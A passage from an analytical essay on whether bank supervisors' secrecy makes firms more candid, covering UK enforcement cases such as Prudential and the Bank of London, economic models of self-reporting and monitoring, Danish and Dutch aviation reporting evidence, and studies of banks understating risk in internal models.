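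Banks must also file suspicious activity reports. Because these duties have defined triggers, a bank can tell when they apply and a regulator can check whether it complied. But a list of specific duties leaves out problems that nobody foresaw when it was written, and no federal banking statute seems to impose a general duty to tell supervisors whatever they would want to know.

In Britain, Principle 11 of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the main financial regulator until 2013, required a firm to be open and cooperative with its regulators and to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which the FSA would reasonably expect notice". The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the FSA's two successors, inherited the principle. The other successor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, has a nearly identical rule, Fundamental Rule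 7.

A firm must tell its regulator whatever the regulator would reasonably expect to hear, even if the firm doesn't think it is worth mentioning. Britain also has specific duties. In March 2026, its regulators published final rules for a common system of reporting operational incidents (Slaughter and May, 2026).

### Prudential's secret takeover

Before 2013, most cases under Principle 11 involved small brokers or advisers who had filed incorrect reports, according to Milbank's *FSA Fines Prudential and Publicly Censures its CEO* (2013). That year the FSA enforced the principle against Prudential, one of Britain's largest insurers.

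In early 2010 Prudential was negotiating to buy AIA, the Asian arm of the American insurer AIG, for $35.5 billion. It planned to raise £14.5 billion from its shareholders, which would have been a British record. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2013), Prudential's directors agreed on January 31 that a leak was the main risk to the deal and that the FSA was one possible source. The next day their adviser, Credit Suisse, told them to approach the FSA by February 3. The directors thought the deal was still too uncertain, and they kept putting off the planned date for the approach, eventually to March 1, a day before the planned announcement.

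On February 12 the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, and another director went to the FSA's annual meeting on Prudential's strategy. Officials asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and plans to raise capital, and neither director mentioned AIA. By February 17 Prudential had told its largest shareholder about the deal. The FSA learned of it on February 27, after the press reported a rumor. The deal collapsed in June.

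The FSA fined two Prudential companies a total of £30 million and publicly censured Thiam. The fines came to about 0.2% of Prudential's market value at the time of the talks.

Prudential's insurance subsidiary, which had to pay £16 million of the total for breaching Principle 11, argued that the principle was too vague to justify a penalty. The FSA's guidance told firms to discuss a possible change of control "at the earliest opportunity" and, at a minimum, before making a formal agreement, which Prudential had not signed. The subsidiary also argued that the FSA had no real work to do on a deal until it was likely to happen.

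The FSA replied that the principle was broad because it covered all of a firm's dealings with its regulator. It said that a deal's possible effect on the financial system mattered as well as its likelihood, and that a firm could not know how much time the regulator would need. The FSA accepted that the breach was neither deliberate nor reckless, but still imposed the fine.

The subsidiary took the case to a tribunal but withdrew before a judge ruled on its argument. The complaint about vagueness is fair in general, since a firm has to guess what an official will later claim to have expected, but it is weak here because the officials had practically asked about the deal. For the same reason, the case is a poor test of a duty to volunteer information, because Prudential's answers on February 12 came close to being misleading.

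Prudential's directors worried about a leak from the FSA even though section 348, Britain's secrecy statute, made such a leak a crime.

### The Bank of London's missing capital

The Bank of London, a small start-up, deceived its regulator more crudely. In March 2026 the PRA (2026) fined the bank and its parent company £2 million for misleading it about their capital, among other failings. The PRA thought the conduct deserved a £12 million fine but reduced it because the companies were short of money. It was the PRA's first fine for a lack of integrity.

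The deception worked at first, according to the PRA's final notice, reprinted in RegAlert's *PRA fines The Bank of London and Oplyse Holdings £2m* (2026). In January 2023 the bank had to prove that it had £38 million in capital before the PRA would lift the restrictions it places on new banks. A senior manager falsified a series of documents, including a statement that showed £10 million from an investor. The PRA accepted the bank's evidence in good faith and lifted the restrictions on February 3.

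In fact, £20.5 million of the promised money arrived on February 28, and the £10 million came a month later from a different investor. Filings at Companies House, the public register, gave the correct dates, so anyone who compared them with what the bank had told the PRA could have spotted the discrepancy.

The PRA caught a later false claim in March 2024, when two of the companies' submissions conflicted. On March 1 the parent had told the PRA that £6 million in new capital had come in during February. A regulatory return on March 21 showed the same money arriving by the end of March. PRA staff asked for an explanation and then for proof of payment. One of the payment messages they received was probably fake, since the investor later said it did not recognize the message.

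The bank also failed to disclose a serious problem unprompted. At times it had lent its parent more than half of its core capital, although the limit was a quarter. Internal emails show that executives knew the correct limit by November 2023. The parent did not acknowledge until it was questioned in April 2024 that a serious problem at group level would probably force the bank to wind down. The PRA told the companies it was disappointed that they had not raised this themselves.

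British regulators do not need to prove dishonesty to punish a firm for giving them inaccurate information. In July 2026 the PRA fined the insurer HDI Global £4.165 million for inaccurate reporting, under a rule that requires firms to take due care.

### How supervisors find out

Prudential told the FSA about the takeover only after a leak, and the PRA questioned the Bank of London because its figures did not match. Prudential had also told the FSA in 2009 that it had made no bid for AIA, when it had. The FSA learned of that bid at the end of 2011, when Prudential, by then under investigation, brought it up in its own defense and argued that the FSA had not seemed concerned about being left out.

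An examiner notices at once when a bank refuses to answer, and can check a false document against other records. But when a bank doesn't mention a problem, the examiner may have nothing to check. The enforcement record therefore includes only the undisclosed problems that came to light some other way, and doesn't show how often firms keep a problem to themselves and get away with it.

A penalty for silence gives a firm much more reason to disclose something that is bound to come out, such as a takeover, than to report a problem that may never be discovered.

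Regulators can also offer leniency to a firm that has already been caught. In March 2026 the PRA fined the insurer UK Insurance £10.6 million for a miscalculation that had overstated its solvency. It was the first case under a scheme for firms that make early admissions, according to *PRA* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm CMS. Such a scheme can speed up an investigation, but usually only after the regulator has found something to investigate.

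### Can examiners demand the lawyers' advice?

Section 1828(x) lets a bank show its supervisor a lawyer's report without losing attorney-client privilege against others. Agencies and banks' lawyers disagree about whether the supervisor can demand such a report.

The agencies believe they can require banks to hand over privileged documents. The OCC took this view in 1991, relying partly on its power to examine all of a bank's affairs. In 2001 its chief counsel, Julie Williams, called examiners' authority over a bank's books and records "plenary", or complete, and said it covered communications with lawyers. The Federal Reserve told its examiners in 1997 that their authority covered every document on the premises. The FDIC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have taken similar positions. The agencies have also argued that section 1828(x), which protects documents that banks hand over,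 implicitly supports them, but that protection would make just as much sense if banks handed the documents over voluntarily.

*Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, a 2018 memorandum by Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms, makes the case against the regulators. These firms advise banks, so they have an interest in the answer. They rely on a line of Supreme Court cases going back to 1890, under which a statute overrides an established privilege only if Congress makes that intention clear. The examination statutes do not mention the privilege. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected the Veterans Administration's similar argument that a law requiring itemized legal bills overrode the privilege.

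The firms also point out that other agencies manage without this power. In 2008 the Justice Department stopped giving companies credit for waiving the privilege, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told its staff to respect legitimate claims to it. Both agencies focus on getting the underlying facts, which a company cannot make privileged by telling them to a lawyer.

The law firms have the better argument about the wording of the statutes. Their comparison with prosecutors is less convincing, because an examiner may need to know how much a bank stands to lose in a lawsuit, and the lawyers' opinion is the best evidence of that. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in 1997 that the courts would have to decide the question, and they do not seem to have settled it.

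Demanding this advice could also make banks less candid internally. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, warned in 2008 that employees would tell company lawyers less if they expected the government to press for waivers. The examiner might then get a report that contains less information.

Many banks may prefer not to contest a request for privileged documents. Lambrakopoulos, Baker and Flinn (2017), in *Satisfying the Banking Regulators’ “Right to Know” While Maintaining Confidentiality*, warn that an agency may see a claim of privilege as a refusal to cooperate and respond with a wider or more intensive review. They suggest offering a compromise, such as an oral report, a presentation of the facts, a summary, or a chance to inspect the document.

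### Losing the supervisor's trust

Banks have to deal with their examiners repeatedly and, as Tarullo observes, usually do what supervisors want even when a request is not legally binding. They comply partly because of the threat of formal enforcement, but they also need good ratings, including for management, and official approval for many of their plans. Agencies often have to consider the quality of a bank's management before approving something, and they judge it largely from their own experience with the bank. A manager who is not fully candid with examiners may therefore make it harder for the bank to get approval later, for example to buy a competitor.

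The Bank of London lost the PRA's trust almost two years before the fine. On April 2, 2024, a week after questioning the mismatched figures, the PRA put it on a watchlist of the firms that worried it most. PRA staff stopped accepting the companies' statements without proof. When the parent sent evidence of a payment, they asked for confirmation from its bank and a tracking number for the transfer. On May 1 the PRA wrote that it was "unable to place reliance and trust" on the companies' reporting, and required them to hold extra capital because of their weak controls and governance.

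Informal pressure of this kind is faster than a prosecution or a fine, and the supervisor does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. But it works only after the supervisor has noticed something wrong.

A bank's incentive to be candid also depends on whether it expects to survive. An internal presentation at the Bank of London showed that on January 17, 2024, it had about £1 million of its own cash available, too little to pay its staff at the end of the month. It had to free up money set aside for other purposes. Executives in that position have little reason to care what their supervisor will think of them a year later.

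## Why would secrecy make a firm more open, and when would it not?

Prescott, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, turned the candor argument into an economic model in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). The paper argues that when a supervisor publishes its information about a bank, the bank faces the market's response as well as the supervisor's, so the supervisor must either accept worse information or spend more on finding it.

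The argument applies to routine examinations, which are meant to protect the taxpayers who back deposit insurance. In the spring of 2009, by contrast, American supervisors ran a "stress test" to see whether the 19 largest banks could survive a continued severe recession, and published the results. Prescott and Slivinski think publishing them was right, because the test was meant to reassure investors and secret results would not have done so.

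### What it costs to tell

Simple arithmetic helps show when secrecy would make a difference. The formula and numbers are illustrative and do not come from Prescott's article.

Suppose a bank has bad news. If it tells the supervisor, the resulting downgrade, new restrictions and repairs would cost it $10 million. If the news became public, the market's response would cost another $40 million. The cost of telling, C, is therefore $10 million if the news stays secret and $50 million if it becomes public. If the bank hides the news and the supervisor finds it anyway, the bank pays C plus a penalty, F, of $50 million.

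Let p be the chance that the supervisor finds the problem without the bank's help. Telling costs C for certain, while hiding costs p × (C + F) on average. A bank that wants to keep its expected costs down will tell when:

p ≥ C / (C + F)

Under secrecy the threshold is 10/60, or about 0.17. Under publication it is 50/100, or 0.5.

The bank that kept a property developer's old loans current by making new ones might face a 30% chance that its examiners work this out for themselves. Under secrecy, it would lose 10 by telling them and 18 on average by hiding it, so it would tell. Under publication, it would lose 50 by telling them and 30 on average by hiding it, so it would keep quiet.

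With these numbers, secrecy changes the bank's behavior only when the chance of discovery is between 17% and 50%. Above that range, the bank would disclose the problem even if the supervisor published everything. Below it, the bank hides the problem either way, so secrecy does not lead the bank to disclose the problems that examiners are least likely to find themselves.

Secrecy makes a bank more open only if the bank can also be punished for concealment. If F is zero, the threshold is 1 whatever C is, and the bank admits only what the supervisor is certain to discover. Hamid Mehran, a financial economist, and Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon, make a similar point in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024). They note that even in Prescott's model, banks have reasons to deceive a supervisor that keeps their secrets, so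 the supervisor must punish those it catches. They also object that the model leaves out any benefit from investors putting pressure on weak banks. They propose publishing more and raising the penalties for untruthful or incomplete answers.

In the example, a supervisor that published its findings would have to raise the penalty from 50 to 250 to get the same threshold as under secrecy. A penalty that large might be possible for a large, healthy bank, but it would have little effect on one about to fail. The law can also cap the penalty, as it did for Rabobank.

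The supervisor could instead leave the penalty at 50 and look harder, but it would then need a 50% chance of finding the problem on its own, three times the chance it needs under secrecy.

The arithmetic also treats the bank as one person. In practice, the lending officer who made the loans may be the only person there who understands them. She could lose her job over them whether or not the report stays secret, so the market's response may hardly matter to her.

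### An overseer that can't do much

Now suppose the overseer can neither punish the firm nor publish what it learns, as might be the case with a private evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The firm loses only 2 by telling the evaluator bad news, mostly through embarrassment and time spent on questions. If the evaluator finds that the firm hid something, the firm loses 5, because the evaluator trusts it less and may end the relationship.

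| Overseer | Cost of telling (C) | Extra cost of hiding, if found (F) | Firm tells if the chance of discovery is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor that keeps findings secret | 10 | 50 | 0.17 |
| Supervisor that publishes findings | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Overseer that can neither punish nor publish | 2 | 5 | 0.29 |

The weak overseer gets more candor than the supervisor that publishes, although its penalty is only a tenth as large. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalty (F) to the firm's loss from disclosing (C), so an overseer with small penalties can still get candor if disclosure does the firm little harm. If the firm wants the evaluator's advice badly enough, it may even gain on balance from reporting bad news, and it will then do so however small the chance of discovery.

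However, the chance of discovery also depends on the overseer. An examiner who can demand any file might have a 25% chance of finding the developer's new loans, while an evaluator who sees only what the contract allows might have a 10% chance. The bank would tell the examiner about the loans but not the evaluator, because only the examiner's chance is above the 17% threshold.

The weak overseer can also do less with what it learns. An examiner who hears about the loans can make the bank recognize the losses and stop lending to the developer. The evaluator can only recommend these steps, and the bank can ignore the advice. This is partly why the bank risks little by telling the evaluator about the loans.

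### Why banks must keep quiet too

Prescott argues that letting banks publish their own examination results is effectively the same as making the supervisor publish them. This is because of unraveling, in which voluntary disclosure by the best banks pushes the others to disclose too.

Suppose four banks have qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the best. (In CAMELS ratings, 1 is the best.) Each bank knows its own quality and has an examination report that proves it. If investors see a bank's report, they value the bank at its quality. Otherwise they value it at the average quality of the banks that haven't shown their reports.

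If no bank shows its report, investors value all four at 2.5. The best bank can raise its value to 4 by showing its report. The other three then average 2, so the bank of quality 3 shows its report as well. The remaining two average 1.5, so the bank of quality 2 does the same. Investors then know that the last bank is worth 1, even if it shows nothing.

A bank that expects this faces the market's response whether or not it shows its report. In the earlier arithmetic, its cost of telling returns to 50 and the threshold to 0.5, even though the supervisor has published nothing. This is Prescott and Slivinski's reason for barring banks, as well as the supervisor, from disclosing the report.

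The ban encourages badly run banks to talk to their examiners, but it may also make well-run banks pay more to borrow. When banks stay silent, investors value both the best and the worst bank at 2.5, instead of 4 for the best and 1 for the worst.

Unraveling can also stop partway. For it to be complete, investors must know that every bank has a report and is allowed to show it, banks must be unable to fake one, and disclosure must cost little. If showing the report cost each bank 0.6, the banks of quality 4 and 3 would still show it. The bank of quality 2 would not, because it would gain only 0.5, and investors could not tell it from the worst bank.

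The 2026 proposals would let banks share their supervisory findings more freely but not publish them. Unraveling is more likely among possible merger partners, who know that a bank has a rating and can ask for it, than among ordinary depositors, who may not know that ratings exist.

The damage to candor would probably be small for most banks. If the only outsiders who learn the bad news have signed confidentiality agreements, the market's response might cost 5 instead of 40, which puts the threshold at 0.23. A bank that is not looking for a partner may lose nothing.

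A weak bank that needs a buyer would have more reason to keep its problems from its examiner, because a bad rating could lower its price or end the sale talks. But a careful buyer would inspect the loans anyway, so it might learn little more from the rating.

### Lower penalties for those who come forward

Secrecy makes a firm more open by reducing the harm it expects from disclosure. A supervisor can also do this by reducing its own penalties for firms that report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how an authority can reduce penalties in this way without encouraging the conduct it wants to prevent.

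Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break a safety rule. An inspector visits a random 30% of the firms and fines any violators $100,000 each, so the average violator pays $30,000. The inspector now offers a fine of $30,000, or slightly less, to any firm that reports its own violation before a visit, and all 200 violators accept.

A firm considering a violation still expects to pay about $30,000, so the offer does not encourage more violations. The inspector saves money because it samples only the 800 firms that reported nothing, which takes 240 visits instead of 300. Violators who dislike risk are also better off, since they pay a fixed sum instead of risking a much larger one.

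In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators report themselves if the reduced penalty is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The threshold in the bank example is the same condition, with C as the reduced penalty and C + F as the full one.

Suppose the bank's examiners have only a 10% chance of finding its bad loans. Under secrecy, the bank loses 6 on average if it hides them and 10 if it discloses them, so it hides them. If the supervisor were more lenient with banks that came forward, so that the bank lost no more than 6 by disclosing the loans, it would disclose them.

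That kind of leniency would fail if the findings were published. Hiding the loans would cost the bank 10 on average, while disclosing them would cost it 40 from the market's response alone. The bank would therefore keep quiet even if the supervisor promised to take no action. Leniency toward banks that come forward works much better when the findings are secret, because a supervisor can reduce only the penalties it controls.

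Leniency still requires inspection, because no violator would pay even a small fine to confess if inspectors stopped visiting firms. In Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting, some inspection is always worthwhile.

Their basic model also assumes every violator is equally likely to be caught, but a bank may know which of its problems are well hidden. If examiners have a 2% chance of finding a problem, hiding it costs the bank only 1.2 on average, so the bank will not report it in exchange for a reduced penalty of 6. The supervisor could cut the penalty for reported problems to 1.2, but banks whose problems are easy to find would then also pay only 1.2 and have less reason to avoid those problems.

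Kaplow and Shavell treat a fine as a payment that costs society nothing to impose, so reducing it leaves society no worse off. In bank supervision, however, part of the cost of disclosing a problem is the cost of fixing it. If loan losses have left a bank short of capital, the supervisor wants it to raise more. Excusing it from raising capital would encourage it to disclose the losses but leave it just as weak.

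### When outsiders can see the supervisor act

Investors can sometimes guess what an examiner found when the bank later cuts its dividend, raises capital or reports new loan losses. If their guesses produced half of the full market response, the cost of telling in the bank example would be 30 and the threshold about 0.38, even though the report stayed secret.

*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015) models this difficulty. Each bank knows whether it is sound or weak. The regulator wants weak banks to raise expensive new capital, because otherwise they will take too little care with their projects. Investors can see whether a bank has raised it. The regulator can check a bank's claim to be sound, but the check does not always work.

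Berlin also assumes that the regulator can make a lying bank raise the capital it should have raised in the first place, but can't impose any extra penalty for the lie. The regulator can therefore get the truth only by being lenient with some of the banks that admit they are weak.

If the check catches 70% of weak banks that claim to be sound, a weak bank that lies has a 30% chance of avoiding the capital requirement. It will tell the truth only if confessing gives it at least the same chance, so the regulator must excuse at least 30% of the weak banks that confess. Investors know that some banks without new capital are weak ones the regulator excused, so they charge every bank without new capital more to borrow.

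If the regulator publishes everything it learns, weak banks have nothing to gain from admitting they are weak, so they all claim to be sound. The regulator then has to check every bank. Where the check fails, it requires new capital as a precaution, even though some of those banks do not need it.

Whether secrecy or publication is better depends largely on how reliably the regulator's check catches weak banks that lie. If it catches 95% of them, the regulator has to excuse only 5% of those that confess, which is a small concession for the truth. If it catches half, the regulator must excuse half of those that confess, and publication may do less harm. Expensive checks favor secrecy, because the regulator does not have to check a bank that has already confessed.

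Supervisors who are bad at finding problems themselves rely most on what banks tell them, and in Berlin's model they must also give the most leniency to get the truth, which is a problem for the candor argument. But this result depends on weak penalties. Berlin says that if the regulator could punish lies heavily, secrecy would always be the better policy, because the regulator could get the truth with almost no leniency.

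Mehran and Spatt also want heavier penalties, but combined with publication. By the arithmetic above, a large enough penalty would get banks to tell the truth under either policy, so the choice would depend on publication's effects other than on candor. The benefit Mehran and Spatt care about is that investors would press a bank's managers to fix problems. Investors in Berlin's model set the price of the bank's debt but do not apply this pressure. Prescott and Slivinski mention another possible benefit, that publicity might force the supervisor to act sooner.

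### Firms that would rather not know

In Berlin's model, the bank learns its own condition without effort. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016) lets the bank decide how much to find out, and shows that a regulator can learn less by insisting on seeing everything.

In their example, a bank owes its creditors $1. It has $1 in cash and some other assets, and it can spend the cash on a project that will pay either $2 or nothing. The project's chance of success depends on which of four equally likely states the world is in.

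| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project's chance of success | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Value of the bank's other assets | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Project's expected profit | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss to creditors | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Expected gain to shareholders | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.6 |
| Does the regulator want the project? | No | No | No | Yes |
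| Do the shareholders want it? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The regulator wants the project only if it is expected to make a profit overall. The shareholders want it even in state 2, where it is expected to lose $0.20, because their creditors would bear much of the loss. In that state the project has a 60% chance of failing, and if it fails the creditors get only $0.30 of the $1 that the bank owes them. The creditors' expected loss is therefore 0.6 × $0.70, or $0.42. This exceeds the project's expected loss by $0.22, which is the shareholders' expected gain.

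The bank can do a detailed study that identifies the state of the world, or a rough one that shows only whether it is state 1. The regulator cannot do either study itself. If it learns nothing, it bans the project, because the project loses money on average.

Suppose the regulator sees every study the bank does. If the bank does the detailed study, the regulator will allow the project only in state 4, and the shareholders' expected gain is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. If the bank does only the rough study, the regulator will allow the project in states 2, 3 and 4, because its expected profit across those states is positive. The bank then invests in all three, and the shareholders' expected gain is 0.25 × (0.22 − 0.08 + 0.6) = 0.185. The bank therefore chooses the rough study, which doesn't tell it which of those three states it is in.

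If the regulator instead promises to look only at what the bank shows it, the bank does both studies, shows the regulator the rough one, and keeps the detailed one for itself. The regulator again allows the project in states 2, 3 and 4, but the bank now knows when it is in state 3 and does not invest then, because its shareholders would lose money. The shareholders' expected gain rises to 0.205.

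The regulator is better off too. The project's expected profit, averaged over the four states, rises from 0.05 when the regulator sees everything to 0.10 when it looks only at the rough study, because the bank no longer invests in state 3. Investing only in state 4 would be ideal, with an expected profit of 0.15, but the regulator cannot achieve this by demanding the detailed study, because the bank would not do one.

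The regulator can get closer by looking some of the time. The bank still finds the detailed study worthwhile if the regulator has at most a 36% chance of seeing it. At 36%, the project's average expected profit is about 0.12, which is higher than if the regulator always looks or never looks.

Whether a regulator should look less depends partly on how much the bank owes. If the bank owes only $0.80, its shareholders bear more of any loss, so a mistaken investment in state 3 costs them 0.2 instead of 0.08. The detailed study is then worth doing even if the regulator sees it, because its expected gain is 0.15, compared with 0.125 for the rough study, and the regulator can look at everything and still get the ideal result.

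Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring works best when the bank's incentive to gather information is either very strong or very weak. If the incentive is very strong, the bank will gather the information anyway. If it is very weak, the regulator could encourage the bank only by hardly ever looking at what it finds, so the regulator does better to look at everything and accept that the bank will know less. The regulator should limit its monitoring only when the incentive is in between.

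Their result also complicates the case for heavier penalties. Leitner and Yilmaz discuss, without a formal analysis, penalizing a bank whose project fails after it knowingly made a bad investment. Such a penalty makes the bank less inclined to invest in bad projects, but it also gives the bank a reason not to find out which projects are bad. The penalty for hiding problems in the earlier calculation has the same weakness, because a bank can avoid it by not learning about its problems. Raising that penalty from 50 to 250 might make banks more truthful about the problems they know of, but it might also discourage them from looking for problems.

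A penalty for any failed project, whether or not the bank knew the risk, would encourage the bank to learn more but could also deter it from some good projects that might fail.

Leitner and Yilmaz suggest that the same reasoning applies to a drug company studying side effects. An AI developer that had to hand over every internal test result would face a similar choice, because a test for a dangerous ability might produce evidence for delaying a release.

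The argument depends on the regulator being unable to choose the study. If the regulator can order a particular test and check that the firm ran it properly, the firm will find it much harder to stay ignorant. But the regulator first has to know which test to order, and with a new product, the firm's own staff may be the only people who know.

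## Is there evidence that firms disclose more when supervisors keep secrets?

Very little direct evidence comes from banking. An ideal study would compare the number of problems that banks volunteer to their supervisors before and after the supervisors start publishing what they learn. Researchers can rarely get these numbers because the records are confidential. Supervisors also seldom change how much they publish, and when they do, other things usually change too. The Federal Reserve has published the results of its stress tests since 2009, but it never ran the same program in secret. Hirtle and Kovner point out that this makes it very hard to separate the effect of publishing the results from the effect of the tests.

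Aviation regulators have better figures, because they count the safety reports that pilots and air traffic controllers send them. Denmark's regulator had to reveal the contents of these reports in 1997, and a 2001 law made them secret, so we can see at least part of the effect of secrecy on the number of reports.

### Denmark opens its pilots' reports

In the 1990s, Danish pilots could voluntarily report to the Civil Aviation Administration faults and irregularities that might have affected safety but had not caused an accident. The law did not stop journalists from obtaining these reports, or protect pilots from prosecution if they had broken a rule.

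In 1997 the authority had to disclose the contents of the reports under the freedom of information act. Christensen (2007), who was the authority's director of quality and analysis, writes in *Learning from Incidents* that aircraft operators reproached the authority and the country's accident investigators stopped giving it supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 figure.

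This seems to be the best test of how publicity affects candor, because Christensen mentions no other change in the rules between 1996 and 1998. The law on secrecy stayed the same, but pilots had learned that strangers could read what they wrote. Prescott's model would predict this fall for a supervisor that publishes what it learns.

This evidence is only one comparison between two years, with no figures from a neighboring country where reports stayed private. Christensen also worked for the authority that had pushed for the later secrecy law. Some pilots may have feared prosecution more than embarrassment, since the police could now read about their mistakes in a newspaper.

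The total also doesn't show which kinds of reports disappeared. The authority lost little if pilots mostly stopped reporting bird strikes, but it lost more if they stopped reporting their own errors, which it had the least chance of learning about elsewhere.

In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law to make reporting in civil aviation compulsory, prohibit the aviation authority from disclosing the reports, and bar prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, the first full year, according to Denmark's conference paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). By late March 2007 the total had reached 20,722, an average of about 3,700 a year.

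These counts are weaker evidence about secrecy than the earlier fall, because the law changed three things at once. Pilots may have reported more after 2001 because failing to report had become illegal, because admitting a mistake could no longer lead to a court case, or because the press would not see their reports. The new system also collected more kinds of report. About 24% of the 2002 reports, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control, and many of these described types of event that nobody had reported before.

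Pilots' reports alone rose by more than 75%, but Denmark's paper does not give the baseline year. If reporting that year was as low as in 1998, a 75% rise would have left pilots' reporting slightly below its 1996 level, even with all three changes in place.

After 2001, the authority shared some of what it learned in an anonymous annual report, which from 2004 included its analysis and what it had done in response. Christensen gives the example of private aircraft straying onto runways. The authority counted 23 cases in 2002, when it started a safety campaign, then 52 in 2003 and 9 in 2006. He reads the drop as an improvement. Private pilots may instead have tired of reporting, although the steady overall total makes that less likely.

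It is unclear how far the Danish evidence applies to banks, because the reporters were individuals. They were most like the lending officer who knows about the property developer's new loans and would not want her name in a newspaper. A bank's management weighs costs to the whole firm, usually with lawyers' advice, and may react more or less strongly than a pilot would. Pilots also benefit personally when the regulator fixes a hazard, which helps explain why they reported anything while reporting was voluntary. Bankers have less to gain from telling an examiner about bad loans.

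In the Danish case, only the accident investigators' reaction involved an organization's own choice to share. They had no customers to lose and no obvious reason to fear a fine from the aviation authority, but they too stopped passing on information once it might become public.

### A prosecution in the Netherlands

Dutch air traffic controllers also halved their reporting, but after a prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and abandoned the takeoff. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported in *Flight International* that reports from controllers then fell by 50%. The head of the Dutch air traffic service said, "We are still suffering because of it."

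The figure comes from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, which was campaigning for laws to protect controllers from prosecution. Criminal trials are also public, so the controllers may have been reacting partly to publicity. Still, reports fell this far even though the court had imposed no penalty.

In terms of the earlier arithmetic, this prosecution made disclosure riskier in a way that secrecy does not prevent. An American bank that admits a problem has no immunity like the Danish pilot's. If bankers react as the controllers did, one harsh response to an honest admission could undo much of what secrecy achieves.

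### Publishing enforcement orders

American banking has had one change that resembles the Danish release. After a wave of savings and loan failures in the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1989 that, among many other things, required bank regulators to publish their enforcement orders, which are the formal actions they take against troubled or misbehaving banks. Examination reports and ratings stayed secret.

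In *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) compared orders from before the change with orders issued after it, between 1989 and 1997. To find the earlier orders, they used public notices that an order had ended and collected some original orders from 1983 and 1984 by hand in the National Archives.

Once regulators had to publish their orders, they issued more of them and intervened sooner. They also relied more on signals that outsiders could see, such as bad assets. Before the law, a bank at the 75th percentile for bad assets was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as one at the 25th percentile. Afterward, it was 1.75 times as likely, according to a summary of a 2020 version of the paper by Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works. The orders also became 46% longer and used more boilerplate.

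Kleymenova and Tomy think regulators were protecting their own reputations. In counties with higher newspaper circulation, regulators were 40% more likely to act after the law than before it, and they acted 31% faster.

The study measures what regulators did, not what banks told them, so it cannot show whether banks became less candid. Examiners relied more on public figures, which supporters of the candor argument could attribute to banks telling them less. But a loss of candor should also have made problems harder to spot early, and regulators intervened sooner. Either banks remained about as candid as before, or regulators began acting quickly enough to more than make up for the information they lost.

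They do support one premise of the candor argument, that publicity hurts a weak bank. Uninsured deposits fell at banks with published orders, especially where newspapers covered the order. Banks that received an order after the law were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks that received one before it, and failed nearly nine months sooner, even though their capital ratios improved. Comparing banks before and after 1989 is risky because the savings and loan crisis was still going on that year. Kleymenova and Tomy's results held when they tested whether the crisis or competition from savings institutions could explain them.

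So banks in the 1990s had good reason to fear an order, but it is not known whether that fear made them more guarded with their examiners.

### Shading the numbers in confidence

Other studies show that banks mislead supervisors even about figures that the supervisors keep secret. Regulators require a bank to hold more capital against riskier loans. Under Basel II, a set of international rules from 2004, a bank can use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default. A lower estimate means the bank needs less capital.

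In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used data on individual loans to study the change in Germany. Supervisors there approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for a while a bank's capital requirements could depend on its own estimates for some loans but not for others. Banks systematically understated risk, and those with more to gain understated it more. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates.

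The loans under the banks' own models had lower estimated risks than the other loans but defaulted more often. A model built in good faith can be wrong, particularly in a bad year, but a general downturn would not explain why these loans did worse than the others.

American data allow a different check, because several banks often share one large loan and each must tell supervisors how likely it thinks the borrower is to default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates of 15 banks on 14,870 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks sharing a loan were judging the same borrower at the same time, so differences in borrower quality could not explain their disagreements.

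Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default risk. Across a whole portfolio, the gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point. That is enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%, without any added capital.

Plosser and Santos give several reasons to doubt that banks with little capital report less risk, and hold less capital, simply because they are optimistic. The pattern also appears within a single bank as its capital changes. It is stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for privately held borrowers, whose finances are harder for anyone else to check. When these banks led a loan and helped set its interest rate, the rate was less closely related to the risk they had reported. That suggests they knew more than they told the supervisor,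 rather than choosing to stay ignorant like the bank in *Regulating a Model*.

In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found less evidence of shading. The nine large American banks they studied disagreed widely about the same loans, but only a few had default estimates that were consistently high or low. Shading may therefore be a habit of some banks, or of banks under pressure, rather than of the whole industry.

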